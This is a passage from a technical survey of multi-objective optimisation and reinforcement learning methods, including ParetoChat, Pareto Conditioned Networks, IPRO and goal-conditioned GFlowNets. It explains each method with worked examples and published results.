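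| Set partitioning | Curved | 8.7 | 27 | 5.7 | 18 |

ParetoChat needed far fewer evaluations. With linear preferences it found the best outcome in 41 of 120 runs, close to the reference point method's 47. With curved preferences it found the best outcome in 29 runs, against 56 for the reference point method. The gap may be wider with curved preferences because some weighted sum always leads to the best outcome for a linear formula, whereas a curved formula may favour a non-supported outcome. But ParetoChat also evaluated fewer outcomes, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

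The misses were mostly small. On the three-objective knapsack with curved preferences, ParetoChat's final choice fell short of the best by 3.3 per cent of the range between the best and worst Pareto-optimal outcomes, compared with 0.7 per cent for the reference point method. Ceyhan also repeated two of the linear tests, instructing the agent to continue for at least 15 rounds. The number of runs that found the best outcome rose from 1 to 9 on the three-objective knapsack and from 5 to 7 on the four-objective knapsack. With this instruction, the agent evaluated about 11 outcomes per run, and ParetoChat's running time more than doubled.

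Ceyhan uses the number of evaluations as a stand-in for mental effort, but the simulated user is a language model, which fills in numbers as readily as it writes a sentence, so it cannot show whether chatting is easier than typing target levels. It also received a guide with examples of requests that work well and an exact score for every outcome, which no person has. The test measures how efficiently ParetoChat's translations lead to good outcomes, but it does not answer the question put to the Málaga students.

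Ceyhan also applied ParetoChat to past data from the company's own system for assigning orders to couriers. That system accepts only weights and priorities, so this test did not involve targets. In one session, with 449 orders and 284 couriers, the user asked for the lowest possible delivery delay. ParetoChat gave delivery delay a weight of 0.8 and returned a plan with 288 minutes of total delay. When the user asked how low the delay could go, ParetoChat repeated the same weights and plan. At the next request it raised the weight to 0.9, which reduced the delay to 285 minutes. ParetoChat translated the request correctly only when the user named the priority method. The delay stayed at 285 minutes, and the new plan was worse than the previous one on another objective, because the company's solver does not guarantee an optimum.

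In the same session, ParetoChat handled requests for something "in between" two earlier plans by averaging the weights behind them, because its solver cannot accept limits. In one case, the earlier plans had pickup delays of 4 and 5 minutes, but the new plan had a delay of 8 minutes. Its other two values did lie in between. Ceyhan concludes that the interface must show users the translated parameters so that they can correct them.

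### Inferring the target from a ranking

In a method Barbati and Greco published in August 2026, the user ranks a few sample outcomes without giving any numbers, and a program searches for an achievement function that ranks them in the same order.

A ranking narrows down the target but does not determine it exactly. If a user of the running example prefers B to A and A to C, then with equal scaling factors, this ranking fits every target whose helpfulness level exceeds its brevity level by less than about four points. Both (8,6) and (5,3) fit, and they lead to the same choice.

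Barbati and Greco's program infers the weights inside the achievement function, which do the job of the scaling factors, as well as the reference point. Each weight multiplies a target level, and a product of two unknowns would make the problem hard to solve, so the program treats the product as a single unknown and divides by the weight afterwards. People's rankings can be inconsistent, so it also allows corrections to the scores of the sample outcomes and looks for the parameters that need the smallest total correction. The user or an analyst still has to supply:

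- the ranking of the sample outcomes;
- upper and lower bounds for each objective;
- the share of the score that goes to the sum of surpluses, as opposed to the smallest surplus;
- the margin by which a preferred outcome must win.

Their one example is a knapsack problem with three objectives and ten items. A formula stands in for the user and ranks four of the 14 Pareto-optimal outcomes. Several very different sets of parameters reproduce the ranking perfectly:

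| Rule for choosing among the fits | Weights | Reference point |
|---|---|---|
| First solution found | (0.24, 0.43, 0.32) | (0, 1, 1.75) |
| Widest separation between ranks | (0.75, 0.13, 0.13) | (0, 8, 0) |
| Most even weights | (0.33, 0.33, 0.34) | (1.7, 1.3, 0) |

The best attainable values are 25, 27 and 22, so all three reference points are far below anything a user would hope for. Shifting a point by equal scaled amounts does not affect the ranking, so Barbati and Greco add a step that moves the point towards the ideal, which changes the last row to (25, 24.6, 22.2). They stress that the result should not be read as the user's actual aspirations.

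In this example the ranking does not show that the user needs a target, because plain weights of 0.6, 0.27 and 0.13 put the four outcomes in the same order. Still, when the program used the last row's parameters to search for a new outcome, it found the one that the hidden formula rated highest, with scores of (24, 21, 18). The simulated user's answers were perfectly consistent, but real people's may not be. For users who can name a target, Barbati and Greco describe a variant that moves the inferred point away from the stated one only as far as the ranking requires.

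## Pareto Conditioned Networks: asking a policy for a return

The reference point method needs either a list of finished options to score or a description of the problem that a solver can use. Many problems have neither, because each outcome results from a long series of decisions and nobody knows in advance which outcomes are possible. Reinforcement learning handles such problems by trial and error. A program called the agent repeatedly observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward until the episode ends. The sum of the rewards is the return. With several objectives, each reward is a vector with one entry per objective, and so is the return.

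Most methods for this setting ask the user for weights. Pareto Conditioned Networks, or PCN, ask for the return itself.

### Relabelling past actions

Reinforcement learning agents usually estimate how good each action is and shift towards the better ones. These estimates change as the agent improves, so the agent is always learning from targets that will soon be outdated. Work from 2019 on reward-conditioned policies avoids this by training on recorded outcomes. Once an episode is over, the agent knows which action it took in each state and how much return it collected from then on. A neural network learns to predict the action from the state and that return, and the user later supplies the return they want. Every step is a valid training example, even if the return was terrible, because it shows which action led to that return. *RvS* (2021) groups these methods under the name "reinforcement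 learning via supervised learning".

*Pareto Conditioned Networks* (Reymond, Bargiacchi and Nowé, 2022) extended the idea to vector returns. Suppose a submarine loses one point for every step it takes and finds a treasure worth 3 on its fifth step. The return is (3, −5) from the start, (3, −4) from the second step, and (3, −1) from the last step. The episode yields five training examples, whose inputs are the state, the return that followed, and the horizon (the number of steps left).

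The network gives each possible action a probability. Training minimises the cross-entropy, which for one example is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the action the agent took. This loss is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 0.11 when p is 0.9.

When the trained network controls the submarine, the user sets a desired return and horizon at the start, and the program updates both after every step so that the inputs keep the form they had in training. If the user wants (3, −5) in five steps and the first step gives a reward of (0, −1), the network is next asked for (3, −4) in four steps.

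In the running example, an episode is a single choice among four replies, A (10,0), B (4,4), C (0,10) and D (2,2). After training on all four, the network chooses B for the target (4,4), a reply that no weight vector would select. For the target (2,2) it chooses D, because PCN reproduces the requested return and does not look for a better one. An achievement function would choose B for the same target. The target (8,8) has no training example, so the reply depends on how the network generalises and is not guaranteed to be Pareto-optimal or even close to the target.

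### Finding better returns

An agent that has only acted at random has only poor returns to imitate. PCN therefore alternates between training the network and collecting new episodes with slightly more ambitious targets. For each new episode, it:

1. picks at random one of the stored returns that no other stored return dominates;
2. picks one objective and calculates the standard deviation of that objective across all the non-dominated returns;
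3. raises the target on that objective by a random amount between zero and one standard deviation.

In the running example, the non-dominated replies have helpfulness levels of 10, 4 and 0, with a standard deviation of about 4.1. Starting from B, PCN might request (7,4). No reply achieves that, but the attempt is harmless because PCN stores the episode under the return it actually produced. Changing one objective by a limited amount keeps the request close to the training data, where the network is most reliable.

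During training the agent draws its actions at random according to the network's probabilities, so that it sees more of the environment. Afterwards it always takes the most probable action. (The next section takes up what randomised policies can add.)

The store holds a fixed number of episodes, so PCN must discard some. It scores each episode by the negative distance from its return to the nearest non-dominated return. A, B and C score 0, and D, which is 2.8 away from B, scores −2.8. PCN also calculates a crowding distance, because keeping only the best-scoring episodes would fill the store with near-copies of a few good ones, and the network would forget how to do anything else. The crowding distance is small when an episode's return has close neighbours on each objective. If it is 0.2 or below, PCN doubles the episode's distance penalty and adds a small constant to it, which also removes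 duplicates.

### Ten treasures and a misleading metric

Deep Sea Treasure, a standard test problem from 2011, has a submarine and ten treasures on a small grid. Deeper treasures are worth more but take longer to reach. With the original values, the shortest routes give this Pareto front:

| Treasure | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 16 | 24 | 50 | 74 | 124 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 13 | 14 | 17 | 19 |

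Weight vectors can select only the two ends of the front. If a step costs less than about 6.8 points of treasure, the treasure worth 124 is best, and if it costs more, the treasure worth 1 is best. The other eight treasures are non-supported points. *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) used a modified map for this reason. Others changed the treasure values to range from 0.7 to 23.7, which removes the concave part of the front, as *Latent-Conditioned Policy Gradient for Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes.

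Reymond and colleagues compared PCN with two other methods that do not assume the user's preferences are a weighted sum. The Radial Algorithm trains a fixed number of separate policies, each with a different mix of the objectives' gradients. MONES learns a distribution over policies and samples from it, but the user cannot tell what return a policy gives without running it. The table shows averages over five runs.

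| Problem | Measure | PCN | Radial Algorithm | MONES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Sea Treasure | Error | 0.039 | 0.667 | 0.687 |
| Deep Sea Treasure | Hypervolume | 22,845 | 22,437 | 17,385 |
| Minecart | Error | 0.271 | 1.000 | 1.596 |
| Minecart | Hypervolume | 197.6 | 123.9 | 123.8 |
| Crossroad | Error | 0.247 | 0.408 | 0.660 |
| Crossroad | Hypervolume | 539.5 | 466.0 | 429.1 |

The error is the largest distance from any point on the true front to the nearest outcome the method found. Only PCN found all ten treasures, although probably not in every run. Its error over five runs averages 0.039, with a standard deviation of 0.087. That is the largest standard deviation five nonnegative numbers with that average can have, and it requires four of them to be zero. The fifth run then had an error of about 0.195. Missing the treasure worth 74 would produce that error, since the next one down,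 worth 50, is 24 points lower on a range of 123.

The Radial Algorithm found only the two ends, yet its hypervolume is 98 per cent of PCN's. Hypervolume is the area that the discovered outcomes dominate, measured from a fixed poor outcome. Setting that poor outcome to no treasure after 200 steps closely reproduces the published figures. The treasure worth 124 then covers 124 × 181 = 22,444 by itself. Adding the treasure worth 1 brings the area to 22,462, and adding the other eight brings it to 22,855. A method can therefore miss nearly every compromise and lose less than 2 per cent. The loss depends heavily on the choice of poor outcome. If that outcome were no treasure after 25 steps, the two ends would cover only 66 per cent of the full area.

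Deep Sea Treasure is also very easy. Cassimon, Eyckerman and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Review of the Deep Sea Treasure problem* that the submarine can reach only 60 cells and that every move is deterministic. The other two problems in the table are harder. In Minecart, a cart digs up two kinds of ore and burns fuel. The cart holds 1.5 units, so most of the policies PCN found lie on a straight line that trades one ore for the other. Weights produce ties or extremes on such a line, but a PCN user can request a particular mix. In Crossroad, the agent sets the traffic lights at a busy junction from image-like input and trades traffic flow against waiting time. PCN's outcomes dominated the others almost everywhere. The exception was the policy of never switching the lights, which all three methods found.

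To test larger numbers of objectives, Reymond and colleagues built Walkroom, a grid with two to nine dimensions in which each step subtracts one point from the objective for the direction of travel. With up to four objectives, MONES matched or beat PCN on the worst-case error, probably because PCN missed a few points on the front, but PCN covered the rest of the front better. With more than four, PCN clearly performed better. The Radial Algorithm was left out of the comparison above five objectives because the number of policies it must train grows exponentially.

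### Choosing from returns already achieved

PCN has no rule for impossible requests, so users choose a target from the returns in its store of episodes instead of naming any levels they like. The user picks one of the non-dominated returns and enters it together with its horizon. In a deterministic environment, repeating the same actions gives the same return, so every return in the store is a feasible target.

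In *Exploring the Pareto Front of Multi-Objective COVID-19 Mitigation Policies Using Reinforcement Learning*, Reymond, Hayes and colleagues (2022) built a set of policies with different trade-offs for Belgium's exit from its first lockdown. Each simulated week from 4 May to the end of August 2020, the policy sets how much contact to allow at work, at school and in leisure. The two objectives are to limit hospital admissions and to limit lost social contacts. Because the contact levels are continuous, the network outputs numbers instead of choosing from a list, and training minimises the squared error.

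The baselines were 100 policies that hold restrictions at a fixed level. For the same loss of contacts, some of PCN's policies led to over 20,000 fewer hospital admissions than the baselines. They did so mainly through timing, for example by relaxing restrictions gradually during the school holidays.

The team also checked whether users would get what they chose. They ran the policy repeatedly for each return on the menu and compared the average result with the request. With each objective rescaled to a common range, the average shortfall was 0.007 in a version of the epidemic model without chance and 0.024 in a version with random infections. The worst shortfalls were 0.046 and 0.068. In hospital admissions, the average shortfalls come to about 1,059 and 3,633. (The paper lists these two in the opposite order, but only this order fits the rescaled figures.)

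Some policies met their target by lifting restrictions before the epidemic had died out. The simulation stopped at the end of August, so most of the resulting hospital admissions were not counted. Other policies on the menu had similar returns and didn't do this, but a user who looked only at the returns could not tell them apart.

Michailidis, Röpke and colleagues (2024) report in *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance* that other researchers have since applied PCN to water management, cyber defence and battery control. Their own method, published in a journal in March 2026, shortens the menu. With many objectives almost every return is non-dominated, so they keep only those that spread the benefits fairly. The method sorts the entries of each return from lowest to highest and compares running totals. These are 0 and 8 for (8,0),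 and 3 and 8 for (5,3), so the method removes (8,0) from the menu. A parameter between 0 and 1 sets how strict the rule is. Sorting treats the objectives as interchangeable, which makes sense when each is the benefit to one group of residents, as in the team's transport planning problems for Xi'an and Amsterdam, but makes little sense for objectives such as helpfulness and brevity.

### When a high return was luck

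A stored return is an outcome that happened once. If chance played a part, the same actions may not produce it again, and the network cannot distinguish the effect of good actions from luck.

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, give an example with two actions and one objective. With their small probability set to 0.1, the safe action always pays 0.9, and the gamble pays 1 one time in ten and otherwise nothing. The training data contain both actions equally often. After unlimited training, the probability that the network gives to an action is

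(share of the action in the data) × (chance that the action leads to the target return) / (chance of the target return overall).

For a target of 1, the safe action gets probability 0.5 × 0 / 0.05 = 0, because it never returns exactly 1. The gamble gets 0.5 × 0.1 / 0.05 = 1. The agent therefore gambles every time and averages 0.1 instead of the 0.9 it could have had. Lowering the target to 0.9 solves the problem here, but the user would have to know that the return of 1 was luck. The same formula holds when the target is a vector of returns, as *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows.

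With several objectives, lucky outcomes also distort the set of returns a user can choose from. Suppose the model has another way to reply, F, which scores (9,9) one time in ten and (0,0) otherwise. Sooner or later PCN stores a (9,9), which dominates B and makes it look obsolete. A user who picks (9,9) gets F, whose average is (0.9, 0.9), worse than even the padded reply D on both objectives. The failures do not correct the mistake, because relabelling gives them the target (0,0), and pruning is likely to delete them.

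Brandfonbrener and colleagues also proved how far the average return can fall below a target, for a network that has fitted unlimited data perfectly. Three quantities matter:

- α, the probability that an episode in the data achieves the target return;
- ε, the largest probability that a step turns out differently from its usual result;
- H, the number of steps in an episode.

If the program subtracts each reward from the target, as PCN does, the shortfall is at most ε(1/α + 2)H². In a deterministic environment, ε is 0 and the agent gets exactly the return the user requested. In the gambling example, α is 0.05, ε is 0.1 and H is 1, so the limit is 2.2, which is useless because the highest possible return is 1. If ε were 0.001 with the same α, the limit would be 0.022. A small amount of chance is harmless only if ε is small compared with how often the target return appears in the data.

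*On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* (Štrupl and Szehr, 2025) reaches a compatible result, proving that methods like PCN that keep collecting new episodes behave near-optimally when the environment is close enough to deterministic. Similarly, the random version of the Belgian epidemic model probably caused little trouble because the states that can follow a decision resemble one another, so the policy can make up for a bad week later. As a precaution, the team also added small random noise to the returns during training.

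Choosing a modest target isn't always enough. In *You Can't Count on Luck*, Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) describe a choice between three actions that appear equally often in the data. One always pays 1, and the other two are gambles that lose money on average. One of the gambles also sometimes pays 1, but it averages −2.5. This gamble accounts for a third of the episodes that paid 1, so an agent given a target of 1 takes it a third of the time and averages −0.17, even though the safe action always pays 1.

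Their remedy, ESPER, labels each episode with the average return of a group of episodes instead of its own return. One network sorts the episodes into groups while a second is trained to predict what the environment will do next. Training penalises any grouping that makes this prediction easier, so the groups come to reflect the agent's choices and not its luck. All episodes of F would carry the label (0.9, 0.9), and (9,9) would no longer be an available target. On a scale where 1 is the best possible average, ordinary return conditioning scored at best −0.02 on the gambling problem, 0.57 on the puzzle game 2048 and 0.80 on Connect Four against a random opponent. ESPER scored 1.00, 0.81 and 0.99. These tests had a single objective, so ESPER would still need testing on vectors of returns.

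Return conditioning has another weakness, even in deterministic environments. It learns from whole episodes, so it generally cannot join the good first half of one to the good second half of another. Brandfonbrener and colleagues built a deterministic problem in which the random behaviour that generated the data produces a useful return in fewer than one in 10^(H/2) episodes of H steps, or fewer than one in ten billion when H is 20. PCN collects its own data and raises its targets gradually, which should help, but it must still happen to produce each improvement within a complete episode.

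### Giving the policy weights as well as returns

Sometimes new episodes are too costly or dangerous to collect, so the agent has to learn offline, from a fixed record of other agents' episodes. In *Scaling Pareto-Efficient Decision Making Via Offline Multi-Objective RL*, Zhu, Dang and Grover (2023) compiled 1.8 million episodes from simulated robots that trade off objectives such as speed and energy use. Each episode came from an agent that pursued these objectives with known weights. They then trained networks on the state, the weights and the vector of returns together.

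The user of this system supplies only weights, and the program has to find a return to go with them. Setting every objective to its maximum fails, because the objectives conflict and the network has never seen such a return. Zhu and colleagues instead fit a straight line through the data that predicts the return from the weights. This solves the problem of feasible targets without a menu, provided that returns change smoothly as the weights change. (Rewards-in-Context, a later method for language models, also turns weights into target rewards.)

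In the running example they do not change smoothly. Agents that follow weights would produce only A and C, switching between them at equal weights. A straight line fitted evenly to both sides predicts (5,5) at the switch, which no single reply achieves. The network also has no examples of B to imitate. Zhu and colleagues assume linear preferences throughout and leave other ways of finding targets for future work.

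Under that assumption, the approach works well. On a running robot, the better of the two designs reached a hypervolume of 5.78 million, close to the 5.79 million of the agents that produced the data. Without weights as an input, the same design reached 4.19 million. When the recorded actions included random errors, the networks matched or beat the agents they learned from on several robots. When the weights were given, replacing a single weighted total with a separate target for each objective made little difference. The better design's hypervolume didn't change, and the other's rose from 5.70 to 5.73 million.

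Zhu and colleagues also plotted requested returns against achieved ones and found that they agreed closely, even for some targets beyond the data. But the plots combine the objectives into a single weighted value. A robot could fall short on speed, make up for it on energy, and still appear on target, so the plots don't show whether a user who asked for specific levels would get them.

In *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (May 2026) give the policy preferences instead of return targets. They combine the objectives with a smoothed Tchebycheff rule, which, like an achievement function, focuses on the objective that does worst. For environments with finitely many states and actions, and under mild conditions on the preferences, they prove that each preference leads to exactly one Pareto-optimal return and that a small change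 in the preference causes only a limited change in the return. The user cannot request an impossible outcome, but has to find by trial and error which preference produces the levels they want.

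## Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation and the role of randomised policies

A trained Pareto Conditioned Network always takes its most probable action, so it responds identically to identical inputs. A randomised policy draws its action by chance. Which kind of policy a designer allows determines whether non-supported points exist, and so whether a user who can only state weights misses any Pareto-optimal trade-offs.

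### How randomising fills the dents

Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, use a small example with two states and two actions, a and b. In state 1, a pays (1,5) and b pays (5,1). In state 2, a pays (10,1) and b pays (5,2). After either action the agent is equally likely to land in either state, and a reward loses half its value with each step of delay. Starting from state 1, the four deterministic policies have these average returns:

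| Action in state 1 | Action in state 2 | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| a | b | (4, 8.5) |
| a | a | (6.5, 8) |
| b | b | (10, 2.5) |
| b | a | (12.5, 2) |

No policy in the table dominates another, but no weights select the one that always takes b, so it is a non-supported point, like reply B in the running example. If the agent always takes a in state 2, and in state 1 takes a with probability 1/4 and b otherwise, its average return is (11, 3.5), which is higher than (10, 2.5) on both objectives. *Multi-Objective Causal Bandits* (2026) describes a similar case in which no other single option dominates not intervening, but a random mixture of two other options does.

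Lu and colleagues prove that in problems with finitely many states and actions and discounted rewards, the average returns of all randomised policies form a convex set, so every Pareto-optimal return maximises some weighted sum. The theorem covers stationary policies, whose action probabilities depend only on the current state. This makes it stronger than the observation that an agent could toss a coin at the start to choose between two policies, because that agent has to remember the result.

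One proof uses the average number of times a policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. The average return is a weighted sum of these counts, and for any two policies, some stationary policy produces the average of their counts. For example, suppose one policy visits a state nine times and always takes action a there, while another visits it once and takes action b. An agent that tosses a fair coin at the start to choose between them takes a 4.5 times on average and b 0.5 times. A stationary policy matches it by taking a with probability 0.9 in that state, not 0.5.

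Very little randomness is often enough. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that, when problems are scored by long-run average cost, an agent can reach any point on the edge between two neighbouring corners of the front by randomising in a single state, as the mixture above did.

The theorem has limits. According to *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), if the designer is unsure about the environment and scores a policy under several possible models of it, the set of returns from stationary policies may again be non-convex. Policies that can use the whole history still give a convex set. The theorem also concerns averages, not the single reply that a reader gets. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that even under scoring rules that favour balanced returns,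 some randomised policy does at least as well as every deterministic one, so such a rule would not restore the case for B.

Language models normally sample their replies at random, so the theorem's reasoning applies to them. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) nevertheless states that linear scalarization "provably fails" on non-convex parts of the front, and cites the non-convex relationship between a policy's parameters and its scores. That relationship can make training difficult, but it does not make the set of achievable averages non-convex. The claim is correct for single replies and may be correct for a network too small to represent the necessary mixtures.

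### Making the answer to each weight vector unique

Convexity still leaves ties, as it did for the mixtures of A and C. In the two-state example, let w be the weight on the first objective. The best policy has a return of (4, 8.5) when w is below one sixth, (6.5, 8) when it is between one sixth and one half, and (12.5, 2) when it is above one half. The trade-offs between these returns are optimal only when w is exactly one sixth or one half, where they tie with the returns on either side. Lu and colleagues blame these ties, together with the preference of most algorithms for deterministic policies, for the poor record of weighted sums in reinforcement learning.

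Lu and colleagues fix this by adding a strictly concave function of the action probabilities to every reward. They use entropy, which is zero when the agent always takes the same action and highest when all actions are equally likely. If two different policies tied for best, a policy between them would have the same weighted reward and a larger entropy bonus, so it would beat both. Each weight vector therefore has exactly one best return, including the bonus, and they prove that this return changes continuously with the weights.

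Fine-tuning of language models usually includes a term with the same effect. As *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) writes the objective, training maximises the weighted sum of the average rewards minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, normally the model before fine-tuning. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is strictly convex, so subtracting it rules out ties. For a reply y with weighted score s(y), the best policy has a simple form, which follows from the training step in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026):

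new probability of y ∝ (reference probability of y) × exp(s(y)/β),

where β is the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the reference model gives A (10,0), B (4,4) and C (0,10) equal probability, D is no longer available, and β is 2. With weights (0.7, 0.3) the scores are 7, 4 and 3. The exponentials of half these scores are 33.1, 7.4 and 4.5, and dividing each by their sum gives the probabilities in the third row below.

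| Weights | A | B | C | Average with penalty | Average without penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.38 | (4.8, 4.8) | any mixture of A and C |
| (0.6, 0.4) | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.21 | (6.6, 3.0) | (10, 0) |
| (0.7, 0.3) | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.10 | (8.0, 1.7) | (10, 0) |
| (0.8, 0.2) | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.04 | (8.9, 0.9) | (10, 0) |

The average now moves smoothly with the weights, so an operator can tune them towards a particular average. This does not help a reader who wants B. From a starting probability of one in three, B becomes less likely at every weighting and is never the most likely reply. It can be the most likely reply only if the reference model already favoured it. For example, with reference probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, equal weights give B a probability of 48 per cent.

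The penalty also keeps some probability on B, so the two averages at equal weights add up to about 9.5, while mixtures of A and C alone reach 10. A smaller β narrows this gap but brings back the sudden switch. With β at 0.1, changing the weights from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.51, 0.49) raises A's probability from 50 to 88 per cent, whereas with β at 2 it rises from 38 to 40.

Lu and colleagues saw the same trade-off in CAPQL, their algorithm for training one network on many weight vectors. On one simulated robot, they tried four strengths for the entropy bonus, from 0.02 to 0.8. Stronger bonuses made training faster and steadier, but the largest lowered final performance. On four simulated robots, including this one, CAPQL earned higher weighted returns than earlier weight-based methods and varied less between runs. All the weights in these tests lay within 22.5 degrees of equal weights, and the score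 was a weighted total, so the tests do not show how closely a user could steer each objective.

### Searching the front with reference points

Some designers have to use deterministic policies. A hospital, for instance, wants a treatment protocol that doctors can explain and that treats similar cases the same way. *Divide and Conquer* (Röpke, Reymond and colleagues, 2024) introduces Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation (IPRO), which works for any class of policies but is aimed mainly at deterministic ones.

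Their deterministic policies may have a memory, which can sometimes replace randomness. Suppose an agent can either collect a package for a reward of (3,0) or deliver one for (0,3), and a reward loses a tenth of its value with each step of delay. Always collecting gives a return of (30,0), and always delivering gives (0,30). An agent that remembers its last action can alternate, which gives about (15.8, 14.2). This point lies on the line between the other two returns, and a randomised policy could also reach it.

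IPRO builds up the front one point at a time:

1. It optimises each objective separately. This gives the ends of the front and a box that must contain everything else.
2. It picks a reference point (a "referent") at a lower corner of the unexplored part of the box, and asks a solver for a policy that exceeds it on every objective.
3. If the solver finds one, IPRO adds it to the front. It discards every outcome that the new policy dominates, and also every outcome better than the new policy on all objectives, because the solver would have returned that instead.
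4. If the solver finds nothing, IPRO discards everything above the reference point.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the unexplored regions are small enough.

In the running example, with D back on the list, IPRO starts with A and C and a box from (0,0) to (10,10). The first reference point is (0,0). B and D both exceed it, and the solver returns B. This leaves two rectangles to search, one from (4,0) to (10,4) and one from (0,4) to (4,10). No reply scores above 4 on helpfulness and above 0 on brevity, so a search from (4,0) fails and closes the first rectangle. A search from (0,4) closes the second in the same way. After three searches, IPRO has found the whole front, including the non-supported B, and shown that it contains nothing else. An unreachable target does no harm here, because each failed search shrinks the remaining space.

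At every stage, IPRO can also bound how much it might still be missing. The bound is the largest distance from an upper corner of an unexplored region to the nearest policy found so far, where distance means the largest gap on any one objective. In the example, it starts at 10, falls to 4 once IPRO finds B, and reaches 0 after the last search.

### What the guarantee assumes

Röpke and colleagues prove that for any tolerance above zero, IPRO stops after finitely many searches, having found a policy within that tolerance of each Pareto-optimal return. If the tolerance is zero, IPRO converges to the exact front with probability one. This second result needs further assumptions, such as that the front consists of finitely many continuous pieces that include their endpoints.

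The number of searches grows quickly with the number of objectives. If every objective runs from 0 to 10 and the tolerance is 1, the proven maximum is 19 searches for two objectives, 271 for three and 3,439 for four. If the model in the running example can mix A and C at random, IPRO first finds (5, 5), then (7.5, 2.5) and (2.5, 7.5), and keeps halving the gaps, stopping after 15 searches.

The guarantee requires a solver that finds a suitable policy whenever one exists. The solver can maximise an achievement function of the kind Wierzbicki introduced, with the reference point as its target, or it can require every objective to exceed the reference point by the tolerance and then maximise the sum of the objectives. For randomised policies both problems are convex, and the second is solvable in polynomial time if the environment is fully known and has finitely many states and actions. For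 deterministic policies with memory the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

In their experiments, Röpke and colleagues therefore used neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, which do not provide that guarantee. If training misses a policy, IPRO wrongly closes the region that contains it. IPRO corrects the mistake if a later search finds a policy in the closed region, but mistakes that no later search exposes remain.

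The team tested three training algorithms (PPO, A2C and DQN) as solvers. It compared IPRO with Pareto Conditioned Networks (PCN) and two weight-based methods, GPI-LS and Envelope Q-learning. The table gives each method's average error over five runs. The error is the smallest amount that must be added to the returns a method found for them to match every point on the front.

| Method | Deep Sea Treasure | Minecart | Reacher |
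|---|---|---|---|
| IPRO with PPO | 0.0 | 0.66 | 5.75 |
| IPRO with A2C | 0.2 | 0.54 | 2.84 |
| IPRO with DQN | 0.0 | 1.11 | 15.02 |
| PCN | 0.0 | 0.67 | 18.95 |
| GPI-LS | 5.2 | 0.42 | 8.5 |
| Envelope Q-learning | 28.6 | 0.42 | 11.41 |

The methods that take reference points or returns did best on Deep Sea Treasure, where most of the front is non-supported. The weight-based methods had the smallest errors on Minecart, whose designers gave it a front without dents. Reacher, in which a robot arm tries to stay close to four balls at once, has a front with few dents. IPRO with A2C still did best there, so its advantage on Reacher probably comes from how well it trained, not from which points it could reach in principle.

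IPRO's error depended heavily on the solver, and on Reacher it was five times as large with DQN as with A2C. IPRO tended to need more experience than PCN on Deep Sea Treasure because it learns one policy per search, whereas PCN learns many at once. For the two harder problems, the team estimated the true front from the best returns that any tested method found, so the errors are relative to that estimate.

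### When the front is in pieces

IPRO runs a separate search for each point. A design that needs less computation, also used by Kubo and colleagues, trains one policy that takes the user's preferences as an input and scores it with a smoothed Tchebycheff rule. *GraphAllocBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this design on a simulated city that divides resources between competing demands. For each objective, the rule multiplies the shortfall from the best known level by the objective's weight, then penalises a smoothed version of the largest result. With equal weights and no smoothing, the largest weighted shortfall in the running example is 5 for A and C and 3 for B, so B wins. Heavy smoothing turns the rule back into a weighted sum, and B loses again.

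On the benchmark's simplest problem, the policy covered the entire hypervolume of the true front. On problems 1c and 3b, whose fronts are non-convex and disconnected, it covered 28 and 30 per cent. The other three methods did worse on both.

The formulas for problem 1c help to explain the failure. The first objective is about 19 when the city produces none of a certain good, and it falls below 1 by the sixth unit. The second objective stays at zero until that sixth unit. The front therefore jumps from (19, 0) to about (0.9, 1.0) with nothing in between. A network tends to respond smoothly to a smooth change in preferences, but here the best response changes abruptly. A policy that compromises by producing three units gets (10, 0), which (19, 0) dominates. Jiang and colleagues did find many dominated compromises of this kind, and only 54 per cent of the policy's outcomes were non-dominated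 even when compared only with one another.

The policy followed the direction of the preferences. On the same problem, it scored 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures whether an objective rises as its weight rises. A user who changed the weights would see the expected trend but could still receive a dominated outcome.

The experiment cannot isolate the effect of the dent, because these problems also give no reward over long stretches, which makes learning hard for any method. The results also varied widely between the five runs, with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points on problem 1c. Hypervolume exaggerates the failure on 1c as well, because Jiang and colleagues measure it from (0, 0), so the optimal outcome (19, 0) covers no area.

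## Goal-conditioned GFlowNets: asking for a region of the trade-off

The experiments in the last two sections compared different algorithms, so differences in training could explain part of any gap between weights and targets. In *Goal-conditioned GFlowNets for Controllable Multi-Objective Molecular Design*, Roy, Bacon and colleagues (2023) came closer to a controlled test by training the same kind of generative model on the same task in two ways, once with weights as input and once with a direction that marks out a region of acceptable trade-offs.

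### Sampling in proportion to a reward

The model is a GFlowNet (generative flow network), which learns to produce each possible object with a probability proportional to its reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead looks for the highest return and tends to settle on one answer. With equal weights, the four replies A (10,0), B (4,4), C (0,10) and D (2,2) have rewards of 5, 4, 5 and 2, for a total of 16. A trained GFlowNet would return A and C about 31 per cent of the time each, B 25 per cent and D 12.5 per cent.

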